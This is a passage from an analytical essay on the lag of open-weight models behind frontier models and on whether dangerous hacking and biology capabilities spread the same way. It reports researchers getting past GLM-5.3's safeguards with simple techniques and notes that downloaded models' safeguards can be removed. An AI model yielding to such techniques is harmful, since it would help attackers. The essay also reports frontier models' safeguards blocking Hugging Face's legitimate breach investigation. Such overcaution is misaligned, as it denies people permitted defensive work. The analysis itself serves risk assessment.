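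Kimi K3.1 Pro is the leading open model. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) describes it as a further-trained version of Kimi K3 with about 3 trillion parameters. When Moonshot launched it in October 2026, it ranked above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. The tests in that index change between versions, so *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which puts models from different years on a common scale.

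On December 3, 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 on the Progress Index, and the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's level 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on November 4, and it will grow by a day every day until a better open model comes out. Estimates differ partly because Raschka gives the lag at release and on one later day, while Epoch AI averages it over every day in a period.

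| Open model | Lag when the weights came out |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (July 2024) | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (November 2026) | 64 days |
| Amazon Ergo (December 2026) | 175 days |

These figures understate how long a new frontier ability takes to reach open models. Raschka measures an open model's lag from the release of the first closed model that matched or beat its score, even by a wide margin. For Llama 3.1 405B, the lag is 71 days, counted from OpenAI's release of GPT-4o on May 13, 2024. But on a composite of tests by the research firm SemiAnalysis, GPT-4o scored 95.5 and Llama 3.1 405B only 86. Open models did not match GPT-4o until that December, when DeepSeek-V3 scored 94.1. By that measure, an open model as good as GPT-4o took more than seven months to arrive, about three times as long as Raschka's 71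 days.

These lags all start when a company releases a closed model. Raschka and Epoch AI point out that companies may have stronger models they have not released, so the time between an ability first appearing and an open model having it is probably longer.

### Fresh tests, long tasks and real work

DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from April 2026, was anywhere from two to eight months behind, depending on the test:

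| Tests | Closed model at about the same level | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks that DeepSeek chose and reported | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | About 2 months |
| Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.2 months |
| AISI's short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| A US government suite covering five fields | GPT-5 | About 8 months |

The second row comes from an online tracker, *How far behind is open-source AI?*, and the last from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI included two tests with private questions. On one, which involves rewriting programs in another language, V4 Pro scored 44% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 60%. On the other, a set of abstract puzzles, they scored 46% and 63%. But V4 Pro slightly beat Opus 4.6 on three public mathematics tests and was one point behind on GPQA Diamond.

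Training on leaked or very similar questions would produce this pattern, but a difference in difficulty would too. Both models scored over 90% on the mathematics tests, which left little room for a gap. V4 Pro was also far behind, with 32% to 46%, on a hard hacking test that CAISI built from a university's challenge platform. The longer lag therefore probably reflects harder tests as well as secret ones. Selective reporting and a faulty setup are unlikely explanations, because CAISI committed to its list of benchmarks in advance and reproduced DeepSeek's own GPQA Diamond result.

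Other new tests also show longer lags than the general indexes. In September 2026, Epoch AI published a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, on which open models were about seven months behind. Kimi K3 ranked third on Artificial Analysis's index that summer, but *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly worse at hacking than the newest frontier models.

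Evidence is mixed on whether open models lag further behind on long tasks. In AISI's July tests, the open model GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short hacking tasks and nearly seven months behind on attacks that took many steps. AISI considers the second figure weaker because it had only a few such simulations, and it could not tell whether the model stalled because of poor hacking skills or poor long-range planning. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) used METR's task-length data and found a lag of 4.4 months, barely longer than the lag on Epoch AI's general index.

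For professional work, the evidence is score gaps, which don't translate directly into months. Claude Fable 5 led Kimi K3 by 92 Elo points on GDPval-AA, a test of professional knowledge work, which on the usual Elo scale means graders would prefer Fable 5's work about 63% of the time. This was the largest Elo gap on any benchmark that Mozilla compared for the two models. Closed models also handle very long documents better. In a test of finding several facts in a million-token text, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 41%. But on another kind of real work, writing code for websites, Kimi K3 took first place in blind voting by developers.

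I don't expect a single correction factor to convert the lag on benchmarks into the real lag. A lag of two to four months seems right for general abilities on public tests, but five to eight months is more realistic on unfamiliar or difficult tests.

### A constant lag and a widening gap

A lag that stays the same in months can still leave open models further and further behind. If the length of task that closed models can complete doubles at a steady rate, then:

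- closed task length ÷ open task length = 2^(lag ÷ doubling time)

Mozilla's estimates are a lag of 4.4 months and a doubling time of 5.5 months for closed models, which makes the ratio 2^0.8, or 1.74. Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks that take a human expert about 12 hours, at least half the time. With a constant lag, the gap would grow like this:

| Months later | Closed models | Open models | Difference |
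|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 hours | 6.9 hours | 5.1 hours |
| 5.5 | 24 hours | 13.8 hours | 10.2 hours |
| 11 | 48 hours | 27.6 hours | 20.4 hours |

The ratio stays constant only if the frontier keeps the same pace. If closed models' task length began doubling every four months and the lag stayed at 4.4 months, the ratio would rise to 2.1. On a test with a maximum score, the difference in scores eventually shrinks.

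Mozilla also estimates that open models' task length is doubling faster, every 3.9 months. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. This projection is uncertain because it relies on what Mozilla calls a simplified reproduction of METR's method, and because Epoch AI's estimate of the average lag has grown slightly since 2025.

The newsletter Interconnects describes open models as perpetually catching up, because closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible. Its later article *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that companies with closed models could pull further ahead by training directly on feedback from their users. A developer whose model runs mostly on other people's computers would get much less of that feedback.

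### What it takes to run them

The leading open models are now too large for home computers. Moonshot's Kimi K2 had 1 trillion parameters in July 2025. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about three times as many, which take up 1,500 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter. An RTX 5090 graphics card has 32 gigabytes of memory, so holding the model would take 47 cards. At the 2025 price, the cards would cost up to $117,500, not including the computers to run them.

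A user could keep the parameters on a disk and read in only the ones needed for each token. Kimi K3 uses about 50 billion parameters per token, or 25 gigabytes at 4 bits each. A fast drive that reads 7 gigabytes a second would need about 3.6 seconds per token, so an answer with 10,000 tokens of reasoning would take about ten hours.

People with less hardware have to use weaker models. In Mozilla's comparison from September 2026, the best model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top on Artificial Analysis's index, and the best one for a single graphics chip scored 23 points below. The short lags in Raschka's table therefore apply to companies, universities and governments with data-centre equipment, or to anyone who rents it.

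Memory prices rose sharply in 2026, so people who buy their own hardware have to wait longer. If the price doubles, a fixed budget buys half as much memory, and the user has to wait until a model half the size can do the same job. At the densing law's rate, that takes about 3.5 months, but it could take far longer for tasks that depend on factual knowledge.

Most people don't need to own the hardware to use open models, because hosting companies sell access to them. In August 2026, eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter had open weights, according to Mozilla. Customers of hosting companies still depend on a supplier, but they can choose among many.

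Getting a model to work reliably also takes time. In a developer survey by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData, open models reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. Developers complained most often about the cost of infrastructure or computing (27%), while 17% said the models were not good enough.

### Who publishes weights

How long open models take to catch up also depends on whether companies choose to release their model weights. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026), a presentation at Harvard, includes a timeline of important open-weight releases. The timeline's four entries for 2023 are from Meta and the French company Mistral, while its four for 2026 are from the Chinese companies Z.AI and Moonshot.

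Open models would have been much closer to the frontier in April 2026 if Meta had published the weights of Muse Spark, as it had done with its Llama models. Instead, Meta offered Muse Spark only as a service. The model scored 155.1 on Epoch AI's index, a score that closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI had passed only two months earlier. Kimi K2.6, one of the best open models that month, scored 151.6. Alibaba releases many of its models with open weights but sells others, such as Qwen3-Max, only as a service.

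American companies still release open-weight models. OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, and Amazon released Ergo on December 1, 2026. But by Raschka's measure, Ergo was 177 days behind the frontier on December 3, about three months further behind than Kimi K3.1 Pro.

A developer that promises to release a model's parameters may still decide not to. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, pointed out in October that "open-weight" was only an intention, since Moonshot had announced the model but not yet published its parameters. Moonshot did publish them, after training the model to be worse at hacking. If it had sold the model only as a service, the lag in early December could have been as long as Ergo's six months instead of three, even though Chinese developers would have been able to build the same models.

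Interconnects expects the long-term course of open models to depend more on economics than on ability. A company that publishes its model's weights lets competitors sell the same model without paying to train it, and the model it gives away costs more to train as models grow to trillions of parameters.

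## Do dangerous capabilities spread in the same way?

If harmful abilities spread as other abilities do, a company that restricts access to a dangerous model only delays the day when others can do the same things. Heim and Pilz, in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, call this delay the critical period. The argument that cheaper AI will lead to more misuse has four steps:

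1. A frontier model gains a harmful ability.
2. Cheaper and open-weight models reach the same level later.
3. People who run a model on their own hardware have no supplier who could monitor or refuse them.
4. Many more people can therefore misuse the ability, and some of them will.

Recent tests support the first two steps well for hacking, but the evidence that misuse has grown as a result is much weaker. In biology, people also need materials and laboratory skills that no model can supply.

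### Open models on hacking tests

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first AI model that could build sophisticated exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws) from start to finish without human help. Anthropic expected other models to catch up, so it gave Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders.

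AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a February 2026 estimate that the length of hacking tasks AI models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, both from April, went well beyond that trend. In July, AISI estimated that open models were four to seven months behind, but warned that this did not predict whether they would repeat the latest jump.

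One test of this is ExploitBench, from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University. It gives a model 41 recent flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript and awards credit for each milestone toward a complete exploit.

| Model | Weights | Released | ExploitBench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Closed | April 2026 | 57.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | April 2026 | 40.7% |
| Mythos 5 | Closed | By June 2026 | 78.0% |
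| GLM-5.2 | Open | June 2026 | 21.4% |
| Kimi K3 | Open | July 2026 | 32% |
| GLM-5.3 | Open | August 2026 | 54.4% |

The scores for Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 come from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), and the score for Kimi K3 comes from a joint test by UK AISI and CAISI. The other two scores come from eWeek's launch report, *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026). Different testers can get slightly different results. GLM-5.2, for example, scored 24% in the joint test.

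In July the open models looked far behind. GLM-5.2 scored little more than a third as high as Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, though it nearly matched it on the science test GPQA Diamond (91.4% to 92.9%). Kimi K3 did not reach the most serious milestone, running code of the attacker's choice, for any of the 41 flaws, while the best models reached it for an average of 20. An estimate of the lag based on general science tests would have been far too short.

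GLM-5.3 closed most of the gap with Mythos Preview in August, about four months after Anthropic's announcement. In Anthropic's own tests, GLM-5.3 built exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that could easily be chance (Blanco, *GLM-5.3*, 2026). Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so its results call for some caution, but Le Fil IA's *Anthropic affirme que GLM-5.3* (2026), an AI-written news summary, reports that CAISI's tests confirmed them.

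By then, a newer frontier model, Mythos 5, had scored 78%. But in the autumn AISI found Kimi K3.1 Pro comparable to Mythos 5, again after roughly four months. So the lag in hacking now looks similar to the general lag of open models, even after an unusually large jump in frontier capabilities.

The ability to find software flaws may spread sooner than the ability to exploit them. On CyberGym, a test of finding flaws in code, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% and Mythos 5 scored 83.8%. On ExploitBench, which tests exploiting flaws, Mythos 5 led by 24 points. The gap may be smaller on CyberGym partly because that test leaves the best models less room to differ.

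Complete attacks are harder still. AISI built a simulated company network in which an attacker must complete 32 steps, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, Kimi K3 reached step 17, and the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two most capable models finished it in six and seven of theirs.

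UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended systems on its own if someone told it to and gave it initial access. The simulation is easier than a real attack because nobody defends the network, triggering an alarm has no consequences, and the designers deliberately left a way through.

Open models were also cheaper to use. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid $12.50 per task for Claude Opus 4.5 and estimated a cost of 28 cents for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which came out five months later. The difference was smaller between GLM-5.2, at $6.12 per task, and Claude Opus 4.6, at $15.17. These estimates use the developers' advertised prices, so someone who runs the models privately could pay more or less.

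### Which of these models can people run privately?

GLM-5.3 has 700 billion parameters, which take up 350 gigabytes at 4 bits each. They would fill 11 RTX 5090 graphics cards, which would cost about $27,500 in total at the 2025 price. A criminal group or a small company could afford this or rent the hardware, but most individuals who want to use the model will go through a hosting company. The third step of the argument therefore applies to far fewer people than "anyone can download it" implies.

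Le Fil IA reports that a lighter version, GLM-5.3 Flash, built a reliable attack on Chrome for $20.40. That figure is based on the prices of Z.ai's own service, where the company could monitor its customers. It shows that the attack took little computation, but not what it would cost to do the same thing unobserved.

Anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards. Even with its safeguards in place, GLM-5.2 never refused on ten tasks in CAISI's tests that asked it to build exploits, though it refused most requests that had an openly malicious purpose. Exploit requests are hard to screen because a security tester and a criminal may ask for the same thing. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, depending on the test. The same techniques never worked on the safeguarded Claude models.

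Much smaller models can already do parts of the work of finding security flaws. After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Stanislav Fort of the security company Aisle tested eight other models on flaws that Anthropic had showcased. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* (2026), Fort reported that all eight detected one of the most prominent flaws, including an open model that uses only 3.6 billion parameters per token. But Fort had first isolated the relevant code, and much of the difficulty in discovering a flaw is finding where to look in a large program. The test therefore mostly measured whether the models could recognise a flaw when given the code that contained it.

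Further training in a narrow field can help a small model catch up faster. Microsoft's specialised security model, MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, scored 96% on CyberGym, according to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*. Microsoft uses it for 90% of routine scanning for flaws and passes the hardest 10% to the more expensive GPT-5.4. An attacker could similarly use a small private model for most of the work and a stronger one only where necessary.

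This kind of training can also work quickly. Z.ai raised its ExploitBench score from about 21% with GLM-5.2 to 54% with GLM-5.3 in two months. Both use the same base model, so the company didn't have to repeat the most expensive part of training. The exact gain is uncertain because CAISI measured the first score and Z.ai reported the second. Still, a group that can't afford to train a model from scratch might afford to train an open one further.

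Small models will probably lag most on long attacks. If each step succeeds 95% of the time, a 32-step attack succeeds about 19% of the time, and at 90% per step, only 3%. Real agents can sometimes correct their mistakes, so errors reduce their success less than these figures suggest. The pattern still fits AISI's finding that GLM-5.2 was further behind on simulated attacks than on short tasks.

### Why hacking skill is hard to remove

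Moonshot tried to limit misuse of Kimi K3.1 Pro by removing material related to cyberattacks from its training before releasing the weights. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports the results of Moonshot's own test, in which models exploit real software flaws:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
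| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 85.7% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model kept five-sixths of the improvement over Kimi K3. Most of that improvement must have come from other training, presumably in programming and long tasks. A model that can find and repair a flaw already has much of the skill needed to exploit it, so a developer can't remove all of the harmful ability without making the model worse at ordinary software work.

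Moonshot's decision also did little to limit what open models as a group could do. In developer-reported results, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, another open model, scored higher than the released version of Kimi K3.1 Pro. One company's restraint keeps a harmful ability out of circulation only until a less cautious leading developer releases an open model that has it.

### Biological knowledge in open models

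Frontier models have also become very good at written questions about biology. The *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting, Medeiros and colleagues, 2025) has 322 questions, mostly about practical problems in virology laboratories. Expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, even with internet access. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and did better than 94% of the experts.

There is less evidence on how soon open models catch up in dangerous capabilities. Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, it tested how dangerous someone could make the model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained gpt-oss further to be as capable as possible in biology and let it search the web. The modified model still did worse than o3, which was almost four months older, and was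 at most slightly better at biology than existing open models.

This suggests a lag of more than four months in biology at that time, even with deliberate effort. However, OpenAI was judging its own product, and open models have improved a great deal since then. In CAISI's July 2026 tests, GLM-5.2 was close to Mythos Preview on general science, scoring 74.5% to Mythos Preview's 83.0% on FrontierScience, a set of difficult problems in physics, chemistry and biology. But a model that solves olympiad problems may be unable to explain why a particular laboratory procedure keeps failing.

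CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than American models did. The test measured only whether a model answered and how much it wrote, not whether the answers were correct. GLM-5.2 is therefore more willing to help, but its help may not be better.

Small models will probably take longer to catch up in biology than in hacking. A model can work out much of a programming problem by reasoning, run its code and try again. Practical biology depends more on specific facts that rarely appear in text, and a small model can store fewer of them. Search could supply many of the published facts, but not the experience that laboratory workers never write down.

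Specialised models may be an exception. Heim and Pilz point out that some models trained only on biological data, such as those that predict how viruses and their hosts interact, might assist weapons development without much training compute. Forecasts based on the size of chatbots and their lag behind the frontier don't apply to these models, which do not need to store general knowledge or write good English. However, users need considerable expertise to interpret their predictions.

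### From written answers to laboratory work

The fourth step of the argument requires that a model help people who could not otherwise succeed. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested this on biology tasks done at a computer. Novices with access to AI models were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The novices with AI also did better than experts on three of the four tests that experts had taken.

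The advantage nearly disappeared in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. Participants attempted laboratory tasks modelled on part of a virologist's work. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with five in the internet-only group (6.6%).

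With so few successes, the trial could not have reliably detected even a doubling of the success rate. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, including growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded against 55.3% of the other group. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, but their interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the true effect could be a moderate hindrance or a large benefit. The trial also used models from mid-2025, and newer ones may help more.

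Bottlenecks explain how a model can be very useful for one part of a project and make little difference to the whole. Suppose a project has six stages, each of which succeeds half the time independently of the others:

- chance of success = 0.5⁶ ≈ 1.6%

If a model raises the chance of completing one stage to 90%, the overall chance of success rises only to 2.8%. Even if it improves the odds at every stage that involves planning and reading, the other stages still depend on manual skill, equipment and materials. A person who cannot obtain a necessary material cannot succeed, however good the advice.

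These limits give biology some protection that computer systems lack. An attacker who uses a model to write an exploit can test it on the same computer at almost no cost and try again within minutes. But the protection will weaken if models get better at diagnosing practical problems from a photograph or description, or if people can hire a company to do the laboratory work.

### Filtering dangerous knowledge from training data

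The dangerous part of biology depends on fairly rare knowledge, which should be easier to remove from a model than hacking skill. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens, and used filters to remove text on dangerous biology from some of the training data. The models trained on filtered data knew much less about the subject and showed no noticeable loss of other abilities.

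The team then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge. The models resisted up to 300 million tokens of further training on dangerous biology, more than ten times as much as models given safeguards only after the main training. This is an important advantage for open models, since users can't recover knowledge that a model never learned.

The filtered models could still use dangerous knowledge that appeared in their prompt, for example from a search tool, so filtering protects best against people who don't know what to look for. The 300 million tokens are also less than a thousandth of the models' original training data, so the experiment doesn't show that filtering would stop a well-funded group with its own collection of scientific literature.

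It is also unclear how well the result extends to larger models, which may infer some of the missing facts from harmless ones. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is more than 400 times as large as the models in *Deep Ignorance*, kept most of its hacking skill, but that could be due to its size, the difference between programming and biology, or both.

### Have attacks increased?

If the whole argument is right, attacks should eventually become more common. Edelman's *US adults are no more likely to face cyber incidents* compares polls of American adults that Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos ran in June and September 2026. It finds no detectable rise in the share who had experienced a cyber incident.

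This is evidence against a sudden wave of attacks on ordinary people, but it doesn't rule out a modest increase. If each poll had 1,000 respondents, for example, a rise from 10% to 12% could easily be due to chance. The polls also provide little evidence about attacks on companies and governments, which might not notice a break-in for months. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights only a few weeks before the September poll, so criminals had little time to use them.

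Blanco cites a similar observation by Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects. By October 6, more than a month after the release of GLM-5.3's weights, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. Lambert considered this a reason not to ban open models. The absence of known attacks weakens the claim that disaster quickly follows a release, but investigators often cannot tell which model an attacker used, especially when the model runs on the attacker's own computers.

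Reports of attacks in which someone used AI have risen sharply. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) collects them from AI companies, security firms, governments and the press:

| Year | Reported attacks | Attacks in which AI did some of the attacking itself |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 27 | 0 |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 |
| 2026, to November 17 | 177 | 79 |

At that pace, 2026 would end with about 200 reports, two and a half times as many as in 2025. The share in which AI carried out part of the attack rose from 16% to 45%, which is harder to explain by increased attention alone. But the count includes only attacks that somebody noticed and published, and AI use is unconfirmed in 143 of the 289 attacks since 2023.

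These figures are compatible with the flat polls. Attackers may be using AI for attacks they would have carried out anyway, just as other people use it for work they already did. Clyde & Co's *AI-powered cyber threats* (2026) similarly suggests that AI's most immediate effect may be to make existing methods faster, better and more widespread. The incident data do not show how much of the misuse involves open models, since the reports name a model in only 119 of the 289 cases.

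### Defenders have stronger models

Better efficiency gives the largest developers more capable models while also spreading older capabilities to others. A defender can already have this autumn's frontier model when an attacker gets an open model as good as last spring's. If the length of hacking tasks that frontier models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, a lag of four to seven months means defenders' models can handle tasks 1.8 to 2.8 times as long (2^(4 ÷ 4.7) and 2^(7 ÷ 4.7)).

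Defenders used the delay after Mythos Preview to find flaws before attackers could. According to Fasano and colleagues, Anthropic's partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Epoch AI also observed a spike in July, when researchers and companies disclosed more serious flaws than the previous monthly record of about 490. It attributes part of the spike to better tools but thinks more interest in looking for flaws may also have contributed.

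Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) notes that researchers can already find many of these flaws without a frontier model, often more cheaply. This weakens the claim that Mythos Preview gave defenders something unique, and means that restricting such models does not keep those flaws from attackers.

Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone fixes it and users install the fix. An attacker needs only one unfixed flaw, and publishing a fix can reveal where the flaw was. The delay matters because exploiting flaws has become the most common way for attackers to get into a system. It accounted for 31% of breaches in Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches, as cited by Clyde & Co, compared with 13% for stolen passwords and other credentials. An organisation that takes six months to install a fix gets little benefit from a model that found the flaw four months early.

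Many defenders also don't have the strongest models. The companies that make these models restrict access, and their safeguards may block legitimate work because it resembles an attack. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach of its systems because safeguards on American frontier models blocked its requests. According to Baptista and Chen of Reuters, Z.ai defended releasing GLM-5.3 by arguing that small security teams and open-source developers also need advanced defensive tools.

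Even with a good model, attackers have to get past ordinary security measures. Johnson (2026) reports in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* that experts expect established precautions to contain much of the risk. AISI's results do not contradict this expectation, because its simulated network had no active defenders. The organisations most at risk are probably those with old software, few security staff and no access to restricted models.

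The defenders' lead helps less in biology. Heim and Pilz warn that attackers may have such a large advantage that even a much better model would not make defence easy. A software company can send a fix to all its users in a day, but even if a model can design a vaccine in an afternoon, manufacturing and distribution won't speed up nearly as much as design. A lead of a few months may be enough to fix the most important software, but it would run out long before most people had received a new vaccine.

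## How can one forecast when a capability will be widely available?

Defenders can plan around a head start only if they know roughly when it will end. Forecasting that date takes six steps:

1. Name the capability and choose a test for it, including the version, the settings and the score that counts.
2. Say who must be able to use it, and what they can spend or what hardware they have.
3. Choose a rate of decline that fits their way of getting access.
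4. Compute a date.
5. Compare it with how long similar capabilities have taken.
6. Turn the date into a range.

The right rate depends on what currently stops people from using the capability.

| Who needs it | What has to fall | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Customers who will switch to any model that has it | Price of a finished task | 5- to 13-fold a year, faster in the first year |
| Typical buyers of AI services | Price per token at constant quality | 1.7- to 3.4-fold a year |
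| People with a graphics card or a phone | Number of parameters | Halves every 3.5 months for reasoning, far more slowly for obscure facts |
| Groups that train their own model | Cost of training | About 4.5-fold a year, faster with a stronger model to distil |
| Anyone who can rent data-centre hardware | Nothing, once the weights are public | Use the observed lag of two to eight months |

The version of the test matters because testing firms replace their tests. Qwen3.8 27B, an open model that Alibaba released in August 2026, scored 52 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index at launch. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B* now lists the same model at 20 because version 5.0.2 of the index uses harder tests. Settings matter too, since the model scores 10 on the new version with reasoning switched off.

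*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) began as an attempt to forecast AI milestones but became an audit of the data. Some benchmarks changed scale between versions, testing procedures changed, and many of the repeated observations came from a few sources. Ten data points from one source can share the same error, so they are weaker evidence than ten from independent sources.

### From a price to a date

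If a task costs C today and its price falls by a factor of r each year, it will cost C ÷ rᵗ after t years. Setting this equal to B, the price a user can afford, gives:

- t = ln(C ÷ B) ÷ ln(r)

Suppose a task costs $1,000 and the user can pay $1. The price has to fall 1,000-fold.

| Yearly fall | Years until the task costs $1 | Extra years if the user can pay only 10 cents |
|---|---|---|
| 13-fold | 2.7 | 0.9 |
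| 5-fold | 4.3 | 1.4 |
| 3.4-fold | 5.6 | 1.9 |
| 1.67-fold | 13.5 | 4.5 |

The choice of rate matters more than the exact price. A tenfold error in what people can afford moves the first date by 11 months, while switching from the fastest rate to the slowest moves it by almost 11 years.

A constant rate is also too simple. Roodman and Bye found that the price of a new level of performance falls at a rate of 75-fold a year at first and 4.7-fold two years later. If the rate slows evenly on a log scale and then stays at 4.7-fold, the total fall after t years is:

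- in the first two years: ln(fall) = 4.32 × t − 0.69 × t²
- after that: ln(fall) = 5.87 + 1.55 × (t − 2)

| Fall needed | Years at a constant 13-fold | Years with the slowing decline |
|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 100-fold | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| 1,000-fold | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 10,000-fold | 3.6 | 4.2 |
| 100,000-fold | 4.5 | 5.6 |

The two methods happen to give the same date for a 1,000-fold fall. The slowing decline gives earlier dates than the other method for smaller falls and later dates for larger ones. The starting point also matters, because the fast early rate applies only to a capability that has just appeared. If a capability is already two years old, a further 1,000-fold fall takes about four and a half years at 4.7-fold per year.

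Past price falls give some idea of how wrong forecast dates can be. Tsinghua University reports that the price per token of GPT-3.5-level models fell by a factor of 266 between the end of 2022 and August 2024. Two other examples come from Epoch AI.

| Capability | Fall in price | Actual time | Constant 13-fold | Slowing decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-level text | 266-fold | About 20 months | 26 months | 22 months |
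| 75% on GPQA Diamond | 725-fold | Just under 18 months | 31 months | 30 months |
| 27% on FrontierMath | 3-fold | About 8 months | 5 months | 3 months |

The first two are probably faster than usual, since people tend to quote striking examples. The third may be too slow, because a cheaper model than the one Epoch AI compared might have reached the same score. Three cases are too few for a proper error estimate, but they suggest allowing for a range from half to twice the computed time.

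Costs that don't fall with the price of the model need separate treatment. If each task includes a fixed cost F, such as paying a person to check the result, the formula becomes:

- t = ln((C − F) ÷ (B − F)) ÷ ln(r)

If checking alone costs $5 and the user can pay only $1, there is no date to compute, however cheap the model gets.

### From a size to a date

For someone with their own hardware, the calculation uses parameters instead of dollars:

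- months = halving time × log₂(parameters now ÷ parameters that fit)

A model stored at 4 bits per parameter needs about a fifth more memory than its parameters take up, to leave working space. A graphics card with 32 gigabytes of memory can therefore hold about 53 billion parameters, and a phone with 6 gigabytes available for a model can hold about 10 billion. GLM-5.2, the leading open model when Z.ai released it on June 16, 2026, has 753 billion parameters, according to Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2*. The table shows when a new model of each size should match it.

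| Halving time | One graphics card | A phone |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 months, the densing law's rate | 13 months (July 2027) | 22 months (April 2028) |
| 6 months | 23 months (May 2028) | 37 months (July 2029) |
| 14 months, about the fastest that Li's data on facts allow | 54 months (December 2030) | 87 months (September 2033) |

In *The Desktop Frontier*, a talk to software engineers, Osman (2026) similarly predicted that a model as good as GLM-5.2 would fit on one 32-gigabyte RTX 5090 in about 18 months, by late 2027. Osman, who runs a company that helps people host their own models, called this forecast conservative. The densing law gives a date a few months earlier.

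By one measure, it took two months for a small model to roughly match GLM-5.2. Qwen3.8 27B came out on August 14, 2026. The programmer Simon Willison put it one point behind GLM-5.2 on Artificial Analysis's index (Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*), while the investor Tunguz put it one point ahead. A 4-bit copy of the model takes up 13.5 gigabytes, but it would probably score slightly lower than the version tested. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* estimates the loss for this kind of model at one to three points.

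The 28-fold reduction in two months probably happened because GLM-5.2 was much larger than it had to be for its score. As a trend, it would mean a halving every 12 days, which nobody proposes. In April, another Alibaba model with 27 billion parameters had already scored 46, one point less than a DeepSeek model ten times its size. A forecast based on a large model's parameter count can therefore be far too late, so it is useful to check how close the best small models already are.

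The match was also incomplete. On Artificial Analysis's test of factual knowledge, Qwen3.8 27B answered 17.3% of questions correctly, compared with 25.1% for GLM-5.2 in June, though the test may have changed slightly in between. Factual knowledge should take longest to fit into a small model. Tunguz also gave the small model 25 routine tasks, such as summarising articles. It earned the same average marks as a DeepSeek model running in the cloud, but wrote more than twice as many tokens and took 7.2 seconds per task instead of 1.1. The judge was another DeepSeek model, so the marks may not be entirely neutral.

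Osman also recalls predicting in December that a model as good as Claude Opus 4.5 would soon run on a single workstation card, and thinks this had come true by March. Nobody else can check whether it did, because the prediction didn't specify a test and score.

### A forecast for a dangerous capability

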